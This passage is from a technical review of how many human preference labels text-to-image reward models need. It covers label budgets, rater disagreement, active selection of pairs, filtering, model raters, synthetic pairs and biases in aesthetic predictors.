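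Some comparisons are also more informative than others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information one judgement gives about the score difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first image wins. This is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.0475 when one image wins 95% of the time. Such unequal pairs make raters look consistent, but each judgement gives only about a fifth as much information about the score difference. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) analyses these near-certain outcomes and finds that the error depends both on them and on which pairs of items raters compare.

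For rankings, n in Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is the number of rankings, even if training splits each one into pairs. HPDv2's training set has only a sixth as many rankings as pairwise comparisons.

### Covering the images the tuned model will make

Even when the average error on the training pairs is low, scores can be inaccurate for images unlike any in those pairs. This matters because preference optimisation favours high-scoring images, whether or not they resemble the training pairs.

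If the images in a typical training pair differ by 0.1 units of colour saturation, 10,000 comparisons give the fitted weight on saturation a standard error of about 0.2. This causes an error of about 0.02 in the score difference between the two images. If tuning then moves the generator's images by a full unit, the error grows to about 0.2. Reducing it to 0.02 would take a million comparisons of the original kind, or 10,000 comparisons between images that differ by a full unit.

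Even this assumes that the score keeps rising in a straight line. If people like a little more saturation but dislike neon colours, comparisons between mildly saturated images will not reveal that dislike, however many are collected.

Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four options and proved that choosing the option with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in true reward on average, however many comparisons are collected. The score of an option that raters have rarely compared is close to a guess, and picking the highest score tends to select guesses that are too high. If each score is lowered according to how poorly the data cover that option, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They note that terms such as the KL penalty have a similar justification, since these keep the model near images that the data cover. That protection depends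 on raters having compared images like those the reference model produces.

Even a very large set of labels can leave gaps. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on roughly 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. The votes came from Arena, a site where visitors choose between images from unnamed models. When the team optimised FLUX.2 dev, an open image model, against this reward alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. They attribute this partly to properties that seldom decide a vote, such as whether every requested object is present. Labels for those properties, or for images the generator produced partway through tuning, would probably have helped more than another million ordinary votes.

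### More raters or more pairs

With a fixed number of judgements, a team can label many pairs once or fewer pairs several times. Suppose one image in each pair really is better, and each rater independently picks it 70% of the time. If the majority decides the label, 9,000 judgements can buy any of these sets:

| Raters per pair | Pairs | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 70.0% | 2,700 |
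| 3 | 3,000 | 78.4% | about 650 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 90.1% | about 100 |

The last set isn't necessarily the best for training, even though it looks much cleaner. A reward model averages over many pairs, so independent errors largely cancel. A majority label also discards information, because votes of 9–0 and 5–4 give the same label. Training on the share of votes avoids this loss. Another judgement on an old pair then helps estimate score differences about as much as one on a new pair, but the new pair also adds new images and often a new prompt. In the weighted-sum model, 1,000 pairs can determine at most 1,000 weights, however many people judge each pair.

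For training, one or a few judgements on each of many pairs is a reasonable default, as long as generating images is cheap. MHP, with three annotators per pair, is closer to this default than HPDv3, with 9 to 19. Experiments outside image generation mostly support it. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used collections of emotion labels, spreading a budget evenly over items worked better than concentrating it on some of them in all 15 budget settings. On one collection, the first extra label on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.583 and the second by only 0.221. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating n documents once each gave more consistent system rankings than rating half as many twice each.

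Evaluation can require many ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings of offensive and toxic text. For some metrics, results under a fixed budget were most reproducible with as many as 100 ratings per item. Their metrics compare a model's output with the distribution of people's ratings, so a poor estimate of that distribution affects them more than it would affect a simple count of wins.

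Repeated judgements also let a team measure how much people disagree about a pair, which a single answer can't show. HPDv2 uses one annotator per training group and ten per test group, which gets most of the benefit of both single and repeated judgements.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

If 70% of raters prefer image A to image B, the best possible prediction is A, which matches a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time. Better training can't raise this accuracy, because the other 30% of raters prefer B. Two randomly chosen raters agree on this pair only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so a model can exceed the agreement rate between raters without having better judgement than any of them.

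In ImageReward's data, two annotators agreed on 65.3% of comparisons, which leaves the accuracy ceiling uncertain. The best possible accuracy against a single person's answer would be about 78% if all pairs were equally contested, but 65.3% if some pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses. The true figure lies between the two. On ImageReward's test set, HPSv2 scored 65.7% and HPSv3 scored 66.8%, although HPSv3 used a larger network and more than twice as many training pairs. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether the gain was small because the extra labels were of little use for these images or because both models were already near the ceiling.

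Combining several people's answers produces more stable labels. In HPDv2's test set, Wu and colleagues found that one annotator matched another 78.1% of the time but matched the annotators' average ranking 85.0% of the time. Testing a model against the average ranking can reveal improvements that single answers would hide. However, a model can predict the average ranking well and still be wrong about many individuals' preferences.

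### What learning curves show

The most direct way to find out how many labels are enough is to train the same reward model on increasingly large samples and plot its accuracy. Few published studies do this for images with human labels. Papers that introduce a preference dataset usually report accuracy at one size, and the closest studies use other kinds of label. For example, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) studies how results change with more preference pairs for filling in missing parts of images, but its labels come from existing reward models.

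Ban and colleagues come closest to a curve based on human votes. They saved their Arena reward model at several points during training and tuned FLUX.2 dev with each version, along with separate rewards for following the prompt. An AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then compared the tuned generator's images with the original's on 1,000 prompts.

| Votes used to train the reward model | Tuned generator's win rate |
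|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The first tenfold increase in votes raised the win rate by seven points, and the next 56-fold increase raised it by only three and a half. With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gain from 100,000 to 500,000 votes could easily be zero. The team ran each experiment once and used the same prompts to choose the best of five checkpoints. The curve also measures the finished generator, which might not improve even if the reward model became more accurate.

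The results also depend on the judge. When PickScore replaced the Arena reward in the same recipe, the generator's win rate was 58.1% with Gemini as judge, lower than that of the version trained on 100,000 Arena votes. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the PickScore generator's win rate was 61.1%, higher than the 56.1% for the generator tuned with all 5.6 million Arena votes. The two judges disagree about whether millions of extra votes beat an older, much smaller collection, so it is hard to claim a precise return on them.

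Theory also predicts diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives limits on how much M comparisons can improve a model's output. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M outputs lies at most √(2 · log(2M)) standard deviations above the average. That limit is about 4.5 standard deviations for 10,000 comparisons and 5.7 for 5.6 million. A second limit, √(2K), applies if the tuned model may move only a KL divergence of K from the reference model. Together, these limits imply that K should grow only with the logarithm of M, so having ten times as many labels justifies only a somewhat larger K.

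Aouad and colleagues ran their experiments on text, using a large reward model in place of human raters. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the best improvement closely followed the square root of log M (R² of 0.992 for the smallest model, against 0.571 for a straight line in M). When the simulated raters were noisy enough to flip about a third of the labels, improvement still grew slowly, but log M fitted about as well as its square root. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

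A team can plot accuracy against the number of labels by training on 10%, 30% and 100% of its own labels and testing each version on the same held-out pairs. The test set has to be large enough to show the difference. With 1,000 test pairs, each judged once, an accuracy of 70% is uncertain by nearly three points either way, which is as large as the gain in Ban and colleagues' generator between 500,000 votes and 5.6 million.

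## Ways to use fewer human labels

Adding more labels of the usual kind brings diminishing gains, so a team may do better to choose its labels carefully or replace some of them. Some methods for doing this need fewer human judgements. Others need fewer generated images or training steps, but still depend on a large set of judgements collected earlier. The methods also differ in how they affect the variety of the tuned model's output, and most of their tests don't measure that variety.

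### Choosing which pairs to label

A team can use its current reward model to choose which pairs people label, rather than choosing them at random. This is called active learning. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a version for language models. For each prompt in a batch, the reward model estimates a lower and an upper bound on the score of every candidate answer. A selection rule uses these bounds to pick two answers, an annotator compares them, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far before the next batch begins. For image models, the candidates would be several images for the same prompt.

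The simplest rule is to label the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%. But a prediction can be near 50% either because the reward model has seen too few similar images, which a new label helps to fix, or because people really are divided, which more labels won't change. The rule treats both cases the same, so it keeps paying for labels on divided pairs. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) mentions another classic strategy, which is to train a committee of several reward models and label the pairs on which they disagree. If people are evenly split over a pair, well-trained models should all predict about 50%, so this strategy skips it.

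Close calls have another drawback, which is that the two images may be almost identical. In the weighted-sum model of scores, the information that one comparison gives about the weight of a single feature is

information = p(1 − p) · Δ²

Here Δ is the difference in that feature between the two images, and p is the probability that the first image wins. If the true weight is 1 and the images differ in nothing else, the values are:

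| Difference Δ | Better image wins | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

In the most informative pair in this example, one option is clearly favoured but not almost certain to win. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend much the same for real reward models: pairs with moderate score differences that also cover the range of possible outputs. They calculate this information for the network's last layer, a weighted sum, and use it to select pairs. Their method outperformed other selection rules across several language models and datasets. Comparing answers to different prompts made labelling even more efficient. With images, a rater would have to judge whether a picture of a fox suits its prompt better than a picture of a castle suits its own. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*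 (2026) adds two methods, one with a mathematical guarantee on the number of labels and the other a simpler greedy rule based on uncertainty.

All of these experiments used text. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) applies the same principle to images, but to learn what one user wants from a prompt. Its method picks the most informative questions about visual features, which saves that user effort but doesn't produce a reward model for all users.

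Active selection requires fewer human judgements but more computing power, because the team has to generate and score candidates that it never labels. Its effect on variety probably depends on the selection rule. If the team selects images to cover a wide range of styles, raters will compare more images in styles that have few existing comparisons, which should make the reward model less likely to score those styles wrongly. Selecting only closely matched pairs can use up all the labels on one contested kind of image.

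### Filtering labels that already exist

A team that already has hundreds of thousands of pairs may not want to train on all of them. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe a filter called FiFA that gives each pair an importance score and keeps the highest-scoring pairs for DPO:

importance = margin + 0.5 · quality + 0.5 · log(distance)

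The margin is the gap between the two images' scores under an existing reward model, such as PickScore for pairs from Pick-a-Pic. Quality is a language model's 0-to-10 rating of the prompt for clarity, suitable difficulty and absence of harmful content. A text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, and distance is how far that vector lies from its near neighbours, so unusual prompts score higher. FiFA normally keeps at most five pairs per prompt.

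FiFA selects pairs with large margins because its labels already exist and the main danger is that they are noise. Yang and colleagues found that images in low-margin pairs usually differ only in style, so another rater could easily have chosen the other one. They also argue theoretically that large-margin pairs reduce the number of samples needed. However, their theorem assumes that training uses a noisy score for each pair. When training uses only a choice, as in the table above, a very large margin makes the comparison less informative again.

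FiFA tuned Stable Diffusion XL on 5,000 of Pick-a-Pic's 850,000 pairs in 18 GPU-hours, compared with 1,760 for the full set. Three annotators per prompt judged images for 400 prompts. They preferred the FiFA model's images 54.8% of the time and the full-data model's 37.0% of the time. The smaller runs also used different training settings, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone. Still, random subsets and subsets of low-margin pairs both did worse than FiFA's selection.

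Yang and colleagues reduced training time but not the number of human judgements needed, because PickScore had been trained on the labels that FiFA then discarded. A team starting without labels would have to collect a large set before filtering it.

The filter could increase or reduce variety. Choosing by margin alone made the prompts less varied, lowering their word entropy from 8.05 in the full set to 7.18. Adding the distance term recovered part of that loss and, in the examples shown, helped the model draw raccoons in the styles of Van Gogh and abstract cubism. But the filter also discards many of the pairs that record a choice between styles. This could protect across-prompt range if those choices lean towards one polished look, but if they reflect varied tastes, it removes that variety from the data.

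### Choosing prompts before generating images

Some of the image groups that GRPO and related methods train on teach the model very little. SPROUT, which Hu and colleagues released in November 2026, predicts which prompts will be useful before the generator makes any images for them. They tested it with direct group preference optimisation (DGPO), which compares images within a group as GRPO does but has a loss closer to DPO's. Each iteration has five steps:

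1. SPROUT goes through a pool of 50,000 prompts in random order and accepts each one with its own probability, until it has eight. In the first iteration, every prompt has a probability of 1.
2. The generator makes 24 images for each accepted prompt. A program scores each image by the fraction of the prompt's requirements that it meets, such as the right objects in the right colours.
3. Training computes a gradient g for each prompt's group, which is the change to the model's weights that the group calls for. SPROUT records the prompt's utility as u = log(‖g‖ / median ‖g‖), where the median is over the eight prompts. A gradient twice as long as the median gives 0.69, and one half as long gives −0.69.
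4. A linear regression learns to predict u from the text of the prompt alone, using every prompt trained on so far. It then predicts u for the whole pool, including prompts that the generator has never drawn.
5. SPROUT caps the predictions at 0.6, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and raises anything below 0.1 to 0.1. The results are the acceptance probabilities for the next iteration. If the predictions run from −0.4 to 0.6, a prompt at 0.1 has an even chance each time SPROUT comes to it.

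The length of the gradient directly measures how much a prompt's images change the model. It requires no extra computation, since training already computes the gradient. When Hu and colleagues used the variance of the rewards instead, the method still beat choosing prompts at random, but by less.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, uniform sampling (picking prompts at random with equal probability) took 2.27 times as many iterations to reach its best GenEval score as SPROUT took to match it. That figure comes from the average of three runs, and the individual runs range from 1.17 to 2.55. SPROUT's prompt selection adds 5–7% to the time for each iteration, so the saving in time is slightly smaller. After 100 iterations, SPROUT scored 0.483 and uniform sampling 0.470, up from 0.426 before tuning. With larger budgets (16 prompts per iteration, or 200 iterations), SPROUT was still ahead on average, but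 three runs were too few to rule out chance.

The predictor is surprisingly weak. For unseen prompts, the rank correlation between predicted and measured utility was 0.03 in early iterations and 0.17 in late ones. Favoring useful prompts slightly was apparently enough. More accurate predictors did not improve training further, and in some runs the model got worse.

SPROUT requires fewer generated images and training steps, but it saves no human judgements here because a program scores the images. If people scored them, fewer iterations would also mean fewer judgements, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

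Random acceptance keeps the training prompts varied. It covered about 790 different prompts in 100 iterations, whereas taking the eight highest predictions each time covered only 279 to 461 and used one prompt 78 times. Varied prompts don't ensure varied images, because the scoring program would give full marks to 24 nearly identical pictures if each met the requirements. Training can also improve one skill while weakening another. SPROUT's score for drawing two requested objects rose to 0.58, against 0.51 for uniform sampling, but its counting score ended at 0.34, below the untuned model's 0.37.

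### Live feedback from one person

For a narrow task, one person can supply all the labels while the model trains. Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, had a person look at a batch of images for a single prompt, mark each as good or bad, and pick the best of the good ones. Used directly as rewards, these marks would treat all good images as equal. HERO turns them into a continuous score by training a small network that places images in a space where good ones lie near the best one. For a good image and a bad image, the idea is to minimise

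loss = max(0, S(best, bad) − S(best, good) + 0.5)

S is the cosine similarity between two images' vectors in the new space, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. If the good image has a similarity of 0.6 to the best one and the bad image has 0.4, the loss is 0.3, so training widens the gap between the two similarities. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the loss is zero.

HERO uses reinforcement learning and rewards each image for its similarity to the best one, so a nearly perfect image gets a higher reward than a barely acceptable one. The generator also starts the next batch from noise close to the noise that produced the good and best images, so the person judges fewer hopeless images. In a test on one prompt, the continuous rewards gave a 91% success rate, compared with 78% for plain good-or-bad rewards.

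The hand task used 1,152 judgements and the other four used 512 each. At ten seconds per judgement, 512 judgements take less than an hour and a half. The table also shows results for having GPT-4 rewrite the prompt without training the model.

| Task | Judgements | Original model | Rewritten prompt | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A normal-looking hand | 1,152 | 11.9% | 7.5% | 34.2% |
| One blue rose in a vase | 512 | 35.4% | 47.9% | 80.7% |
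| A black cat inside a cardboard box | 512 | 42.2% | 36.5% | 75.0% |
| A narcissus and its reflection in water | 512 | 40.6% | 27.6% | 91.2% |
| Mountains seen from a train window | 512 | 41.2% | 93.8% | 99.5% |

An earlier method, D3PO, needed about 5,000 judgements to reach 33.3% on hands. The train window task hardly needed human labels, since a better prompt achieved most of the gain. On the four smaller tasks, the person who gave the feedback also judged the results. That suits a personal tool, but it is a weak test of whether others would agree.

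A large general dataset could not replace these few judgements. When Hiranaka and colleagues instead used PickScore, a reward model trained on such a dataset, the success rate on the train window task fell to 37.5%, below the original model's. They suggest this happened because people generally prefer a landscape without a window frame in it.

HERO needs fewer human judgements because each run concentrates on one prompt and one person's wishes. Its images for a prompt were slightly less varied than the original model's, as measured by the average similarity between pairs of images. Some loss of variety is expected, because HERO rewards similarity to one picture and starts half of each new batch from noise near that picture's. The tuning can also affect other prompts. One evaluator preferred green mountains and another snowy ones, and these preferences also showed in their tuned models' images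 for a prompt about a hiker on a hill.

### Vision-language models as raters

HERO still needs a person at the screen. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can rate images around the clock. Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, used GPT-4 Vision to build a dataset of 1.2 million choices called VisionPrefer. The model rated each image for match with the prompt, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness, and explained its ratings. The team averaged the four ratings to rank the images and trained a reward model, VP-Score, on the rankings. It then tested VP-Score on human choices from three datasets:

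| Reward model | Source of labels | ImageReward | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Hired annotators | 65.1% | 74.0% | 61.1% |
| PickScore | Web users | 62.9% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| HPSv2 | Hired annotators | 65.7% | 83.3% | 67.4% |
| VP-Score | GPT-4 Vision | 66.3% | 79.4% | 67.1% |

PickScore and HPSv2 each come first on data collected in the same way as their own training data. VP-Score has no such advantage on any of the three tests, but it is never more than four points behind the leader. It also beats ImageReward, which has the same network design, on all three. But VisionPrefer has almost nine times as many choices as ImageReward's dataset, so the comparison doesn't show that one choice by GPT-4 Vision is as good as one by a person.

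These tests date from early 2024 and used images from the generators of that time. Today's models are far stronger, both as raters and as generators, but more recent work points to a weakness in the raters that overall accuracy can hide. According to the *Krea 2 Technical Report* by Lee, Millon and colleagues, the image company Krea found that general-purpose model judges often miss extra fingers, malformed limbs and distorted text that people notice at once, and it trained a separate model to detect such faults.

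Training a model rater on human choices can make its ratings agree more closely with people's. *Test-Time Reasoning Through Visual Human Preferences with VLMs and Soft Rewards* (2025) does this with the human-labelled pairs from ImageReward and HPDv2. This approach still requires human labels, but the trained rater can judge any number of new images without new labels.

The form of a rater's answers matters too. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that raters that answer in words usually say yes or no or give a score on a short scale. If such a rater gives every image in a GRPO group four out of five, the image generator learns nothing about quality from that group. A rater that compares two images at a time avoids this problem, but its choice may depend on which image comes first. Krea tried a rater of this kind but chose an ordinary Bradley–Terry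 reward model, which scores each image separately and runs faster.

Using models as raters reduces the number of human judgements needed, but not the number of images or training steps. Model raters are safest on questions with checkable answers, such as whether the picture contains both a cat and a lamp. Krea breaks each prompt into such requirements and checks each one separately, leaving overall appeal to a reward model trained on preference pairs. Using a model to rate appeal is riskier for variety, because it applies the same aesthetic standard to every image.

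A team can also let a reward model label the image pairs it is confident about and send the uncertain pairs to people. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* uses a similar split for text, with a low-compute reward model that passes uncertain pairs to a stronger model. This split wouldn't catch confident mistakes, such as a high score for a hand with six fingers, so people should also check a random sample of the pairs the model is confident about.

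### Photographs and damaged copies

Another substitute dispenses with the rater. If a program damages a good photograph, the original should beat the copy, and nobody has to be asked. Chen and colleagues built 512 training pairs this way from 25,096 professional photographs in HPDv3:

- They kept the photographs with above-average colourfulness, which left 10,475.
- A program found the most eye-catching region of each photograph, and an old version of Stable Diffusion repainted it, usually badly.
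- They dropped pairs in which PickScore rated the original and the copy almost equally, which left 4,041.
- They kept the 512 pairs whose originals had the highest PickScores.

The whole process took about 52 GPU-hours. Training then had two stages. The first moved the model towards the photographs by contrasting them with images the model was producing, and the second applied DPO to the 512 pairs. The first stage matters at least as much as the pairs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first stage alone raised PickScore from 20.65 to 20.87, the second alone raised it to 20.74, and both together raised it to 21.04.

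| Model | Training pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untuned | none | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 |
| With standard DPO | 851,000 labelled by people | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 |
| With photographs | 512 | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, untuned | none | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 |
| With standard DPO | 851,000 labelled by people | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 |
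| With photographs | 512 | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 |

In a study with 18 participants and 60 prompts, people also preferred the photograph-trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to both the untuned model and the DPO version. The result held even for anime and concept art, which don't look like photographs. But each of those categories had only 15 prompts, so the 60% win rate over DPO for anime means nine prompts.

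The method needs no new human judgements, but earlier human choices shaped its 512 pairs at every stage. Photographers took the pictures, photography sites selected them, and the people who built HPDv3 filtered them for aesthetics. PickScore, which ranked them, was trained on hundreds of thousands of human choices. When Chen and colleagues skipped all their own filtering, the model scored 20.88 on PickScore and 0.22 on ImageReward. Those scores are better than with no tuning but worse than with DPO on human labels, so the selection by PickScore accounts for part of the main result.

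The photographs may make a model's output more varied in one respect and less varied in another. Using them after Flow-GRPO made lighting more realistic and colours more natural, and in the examples shown, the pictures looked less alike. But the colourfulness filter removes more than half of the photographs, including flat, muted ones that a designer might want a model to imitate. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether images generated from the same prompt became more similar.

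Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, create new training pairs by damaging copies of images that people preferred. Their method, PrefLens, starts with 7,459 human-labelled pairs and applies random combinations of small changes to the preferred image in each pair. It drops the copies that two reward models score almost the same as the original, and keeps a varied selection of the rest as the rejected images in new pairs. One human judgement then yields many pairs, but no person has confirmed that each copy is worse. If the changes included blur, a model trained on these pairs could learn to avoid it even when a prompt asks for motion blur. Lee and colleagues at Krea make a similar complaint about automatic quality filters, which may reject softness that a photographer intended.

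### Synthetic pairs first, human labels last

For Krea 2, a family of image models from June 2026, Krea uses synthetic preference pairs for most of the preference training and human annotations only in the last stage. In the first stage, it generates synthetic pairs on a large scale with a strategy similar to delta learning, in which a model learns from the difference between a better and a worse output even if neither is excellent. Most pairs contain at least one image from the model in training, so the comparisons concern what it currently produces. The second stage, which Krea calls calibration, uses only human annotations, collected in house from people who know the model's strengths, weaknesses and quirks.

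It makes sense to train on synthetic pairs before human labels. The synthetic pairs can teach the model to avoid obvious faults, so experts don't have to spend time labeling them. Experts can then compare images without those faults, and their labels can correct mistakes that the synthetic pairs introduced. If the human stage came first, the synthetic pairs could undo its effects.

This saves human judgements but still requires many generated images and a lot of training. A small group of colleagues, who may have similar tastes, also still makes the final decision. Krea wants its models to cover many styles and adds a reward for variety elsewhere in the system. It also keeps AI-generated images out of pre-training, because Lee and colleagues found that even a small proportion of them biased the model's output. Synthetic preference pairs could also introduce biases, which the human stage would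 need to correct.

### Do substitutes multiply one taste?

Most of these methods stretch a small or old set of judgements over a much larger number of images. The obvious objection is that they also stretch the taste of a few people, or of one model, and give it the appearance of a large consensus. A simple calculation shows when this is a serious problem. Suppose that each rater likes saturated colour somewhat more or less than the average person does. If k raters give N judgements in total, the typical error in the estimated taste for saturation is

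error = √(τ²/k + s²/N)

Here τ is the typical size of a rater's personal leaning and s is the noise in a single judgement. More labels from the same source average out the noise but don't reduce the leaning. With invented values of τ = 0.3 and s = 1, a million labels from one rater have an error of 0.30, while 5,000 labels split among 50 raters have an error of 0.045.

The calculation assumes that people's leanings are independent, so it overestimates how well a panel of colleagues or young enthusiasts represents average taste, since their tastes probably lean the same way. It may also underestimate model raters, because a model that has learned from millions of people could be closer to the average than any one person is. VP-Score's results partly support this, since it predicted the choices of three quite different groups of people about as well as reward models trained on human labels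 did. Adding more model raters helps only if their leanings differ, and models that learned from similar data may well have the same leanings.

FiFA gives a clearer sign of the problem. When Yang and colleagues filtered HPDv2's pairs with HPSv2 and tuned Stable Diffusion XL on the result, the HPSv2 score on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts rose from 26.85 to 27.26. PickScore fell from 22.28 to 22.24, although training on all the pairs had raised it slightly. The filter had improved the images according to HPSv2, but not according to PickScore, which is also based on human choices. With Chen and colleagues' photographs, by contrast, scores that had played no part in choosing them also rose.

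The objection is weakest against HERO, as long as the same person trains and uses the model, because the model should then learn that person's taste. It is strongest when a company uses one rater's judgments to train a model for millions of users.

Before relying on a substitute for human raters, a team can test whether it favors a particular feature, such as high saturation. The test uses pairs of images on which human raters split evenly and in which one image is more saturated than the other. An unbiased rater would choose the more saturated image about half the time. If the substitute chooses it 60% of the time, about 190 pairs are enough to detect the difference with 80% power. HPDv2's test set, in which ten people ranked every group of images, is one source of such pairs, though its images are old. The same test works for smooth skin, golden light or any other feature that a program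 can measure.

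## What a single score does when people disagree

Recruiting varied raters stops one person's taste from dominating a dataset, but a reward model still gives each image only one score for its prompt. Suppose raters compare a glossy and a matte picture of the same fox, equally good in every other way. Of these raters, 60% always prefer glossy pictures and 40% always prefer matte ones. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of votes, so training arrives at

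r(glossy) − r(matte) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

This gap describes the vote correctly, but it would be the same if everyone shared a mild preference, which nobody in the example has. The score can't show that there are two groups. A generator that simply maximised it would make every picture glossy, so 40% of people would always get the version they like less. DPO has the same limitation, because it fits the same probabilities with an implied score.

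### Noise, lasting disagreement and indifference

The same 60% could arise in other ways. Every rater might slightly prefer glossy pictures and pick them 60% of the time, depending on mood or attention. Or 20% of raters might always prefer glossy pictures while the other 80% see no difference and choose at random.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that these three cases can't be separated by collecting more labels if each label is an anonymous choice between two images. All three produce identical data, so no test can do better than guess. Two changes to the questions solve the problem. Asking the same rater again shows how much of the disagreement lasts, and offering a "no preference" answer shows how many people are indifferent.

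| What lies behind the 60% | Two different raters disagree | The same rater changes their answer | "No preference" answers, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly to glossy | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always glossy, 40% always matte | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always glossy, 80% indifferent | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Saravanan and colleagues show that the lasting part of the disagreement is twice the difference between the first two percentages. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is 0 in the first row, 0.96 in the second and 0.16 in the third.

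A few repeated questions are enough to detect an extreme case. If five raters each answer twice and none changes their answer, pure noise is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce that result only about 4% of the time. But raters may remember their first answer, which would make random answers look like stable preferences. Showing them a different glossy and matte pair the second time avoids this, as long as their taste carries over between pairs. Researchers can only check this if the dataset records which rater gave each answer. Pick-a-Pic, which has anonymous user identifiers and a tie option, comes closest to what is needed.

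Disagreement that persists when raters repeat their judgments can come from a difference in taste or from a rater misreading the instructions the same way every time. Repeated ratings show only that the disagreement is stable, so the developer still has to decide whether it deserves any weight.

### Training only on consensus

A common way to handle disagreement is to drop the pairs that raters disagree on. For the annotated part of HPSv3's training data, Ma and colleagues kept pairs with a confidence level above 95% among their 9 to 19 raters, though elsewhere the paper gives a threshold of 90% agreement. They don't define confidence. If it means the share of raters who chose the same image, only unanimous pairs can exceed 95%, because even 18 out of 19 is 94.7%.

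With nine raters and a rule of unanimity, a pair's chance of passing depends heavily on how people in general would split over it:

| Split among all potential raters | Chance that nine raters are unanimous |
|---|---|
| 99% to 1% | 91% |
| 95% to 5% | 63% |
| 80% to 20% | 13% |
| 60% to 40% | 1% |

This filter works well for finding obvious faults. When one fox has five legs and the other has four, nearly everyone agrees, and little is lost by discarding a pair because of a few careless answers. But when people compare glossy and matte pictures, the filter removes 99% of the evidence that their preferences differ.

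The contested pairs that do pass exaggerate the preference for glossy. Nine raters are much more likely to agree on glossy by chance than on matte, so glossy wins in 97% of the surviving pairs. A reward model trained on those pairs alone would learn a gap of 3.65, nine times the original 0.41. The problem affects HPSv3 less than these numbers suggest, because one person's choice set the label for more than half of its training pairs.

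HPSv3 also has a loss function meant to handle inconsistent labels. The network predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score, and the probability that one image wins is an average over both spreads. Wide spreads pull the prediction towards 50%, so the model can represent uncertainty about a pair. It still can't represent the reason for that uncertainty, and training on unanimous pairs gives it few examples of real disagreement.

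Filtering out unreliable people preserves more of the real disagreement about taste than filtering out contested pairs. Before training their Arena reward model, Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts. This leaves honest disagreement in the data, as long as the test for carelessness doesn't penalize voters for disagreeing with the majority.

Another option is to ask narrower questions, as the MHP team did. *HPSv3++* (2026), a successor to HPSv3, uses 95,000 pairs labelled for how well the image follows the text and 117,000 labelled for aesthetic quality. But separate labels don't help when people disagree about which image is more beautiful.

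### The LAION-Aesthetics predictor

An average of people's ratings can affect an image model even before preference optimisation begins. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which gives any image a single aesthetic score on a scale of 1 to 10, came from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. Researchers at Stability AI pre-trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images that the predictor had selected, and many papers use its scores to judge generated images. For *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026), the researchers audited the predictor and traced its origins through code, datasets and an unlisted video. It learned from three collections of ratings:

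| Collection | Images | Raters | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Users of an English-language photo contest site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings in the second collection. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone. He chose its design and how to weight the three collections partly by looking at the results and following his own taste.

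Training on average ratings discarded the spread of the votes, which AVA had recorded. A photograph that everyone rates 5 has the same average as one that half the voters rate 2 and the other half rate 8. The AVA paper found that images with widely spread votes tended to be unconventional, for example in their photographic technique. The predictor therefore can't distinguish a daring picture that divides people from a mediocre one with the same average.

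The scores also lost their context. Contest users rated each photograph against a theme, and entries for themes such as fear received lower scores. The predictor treats these scores as absolute, so it may have learned to give low scores to grim pictures that suited their theme well.

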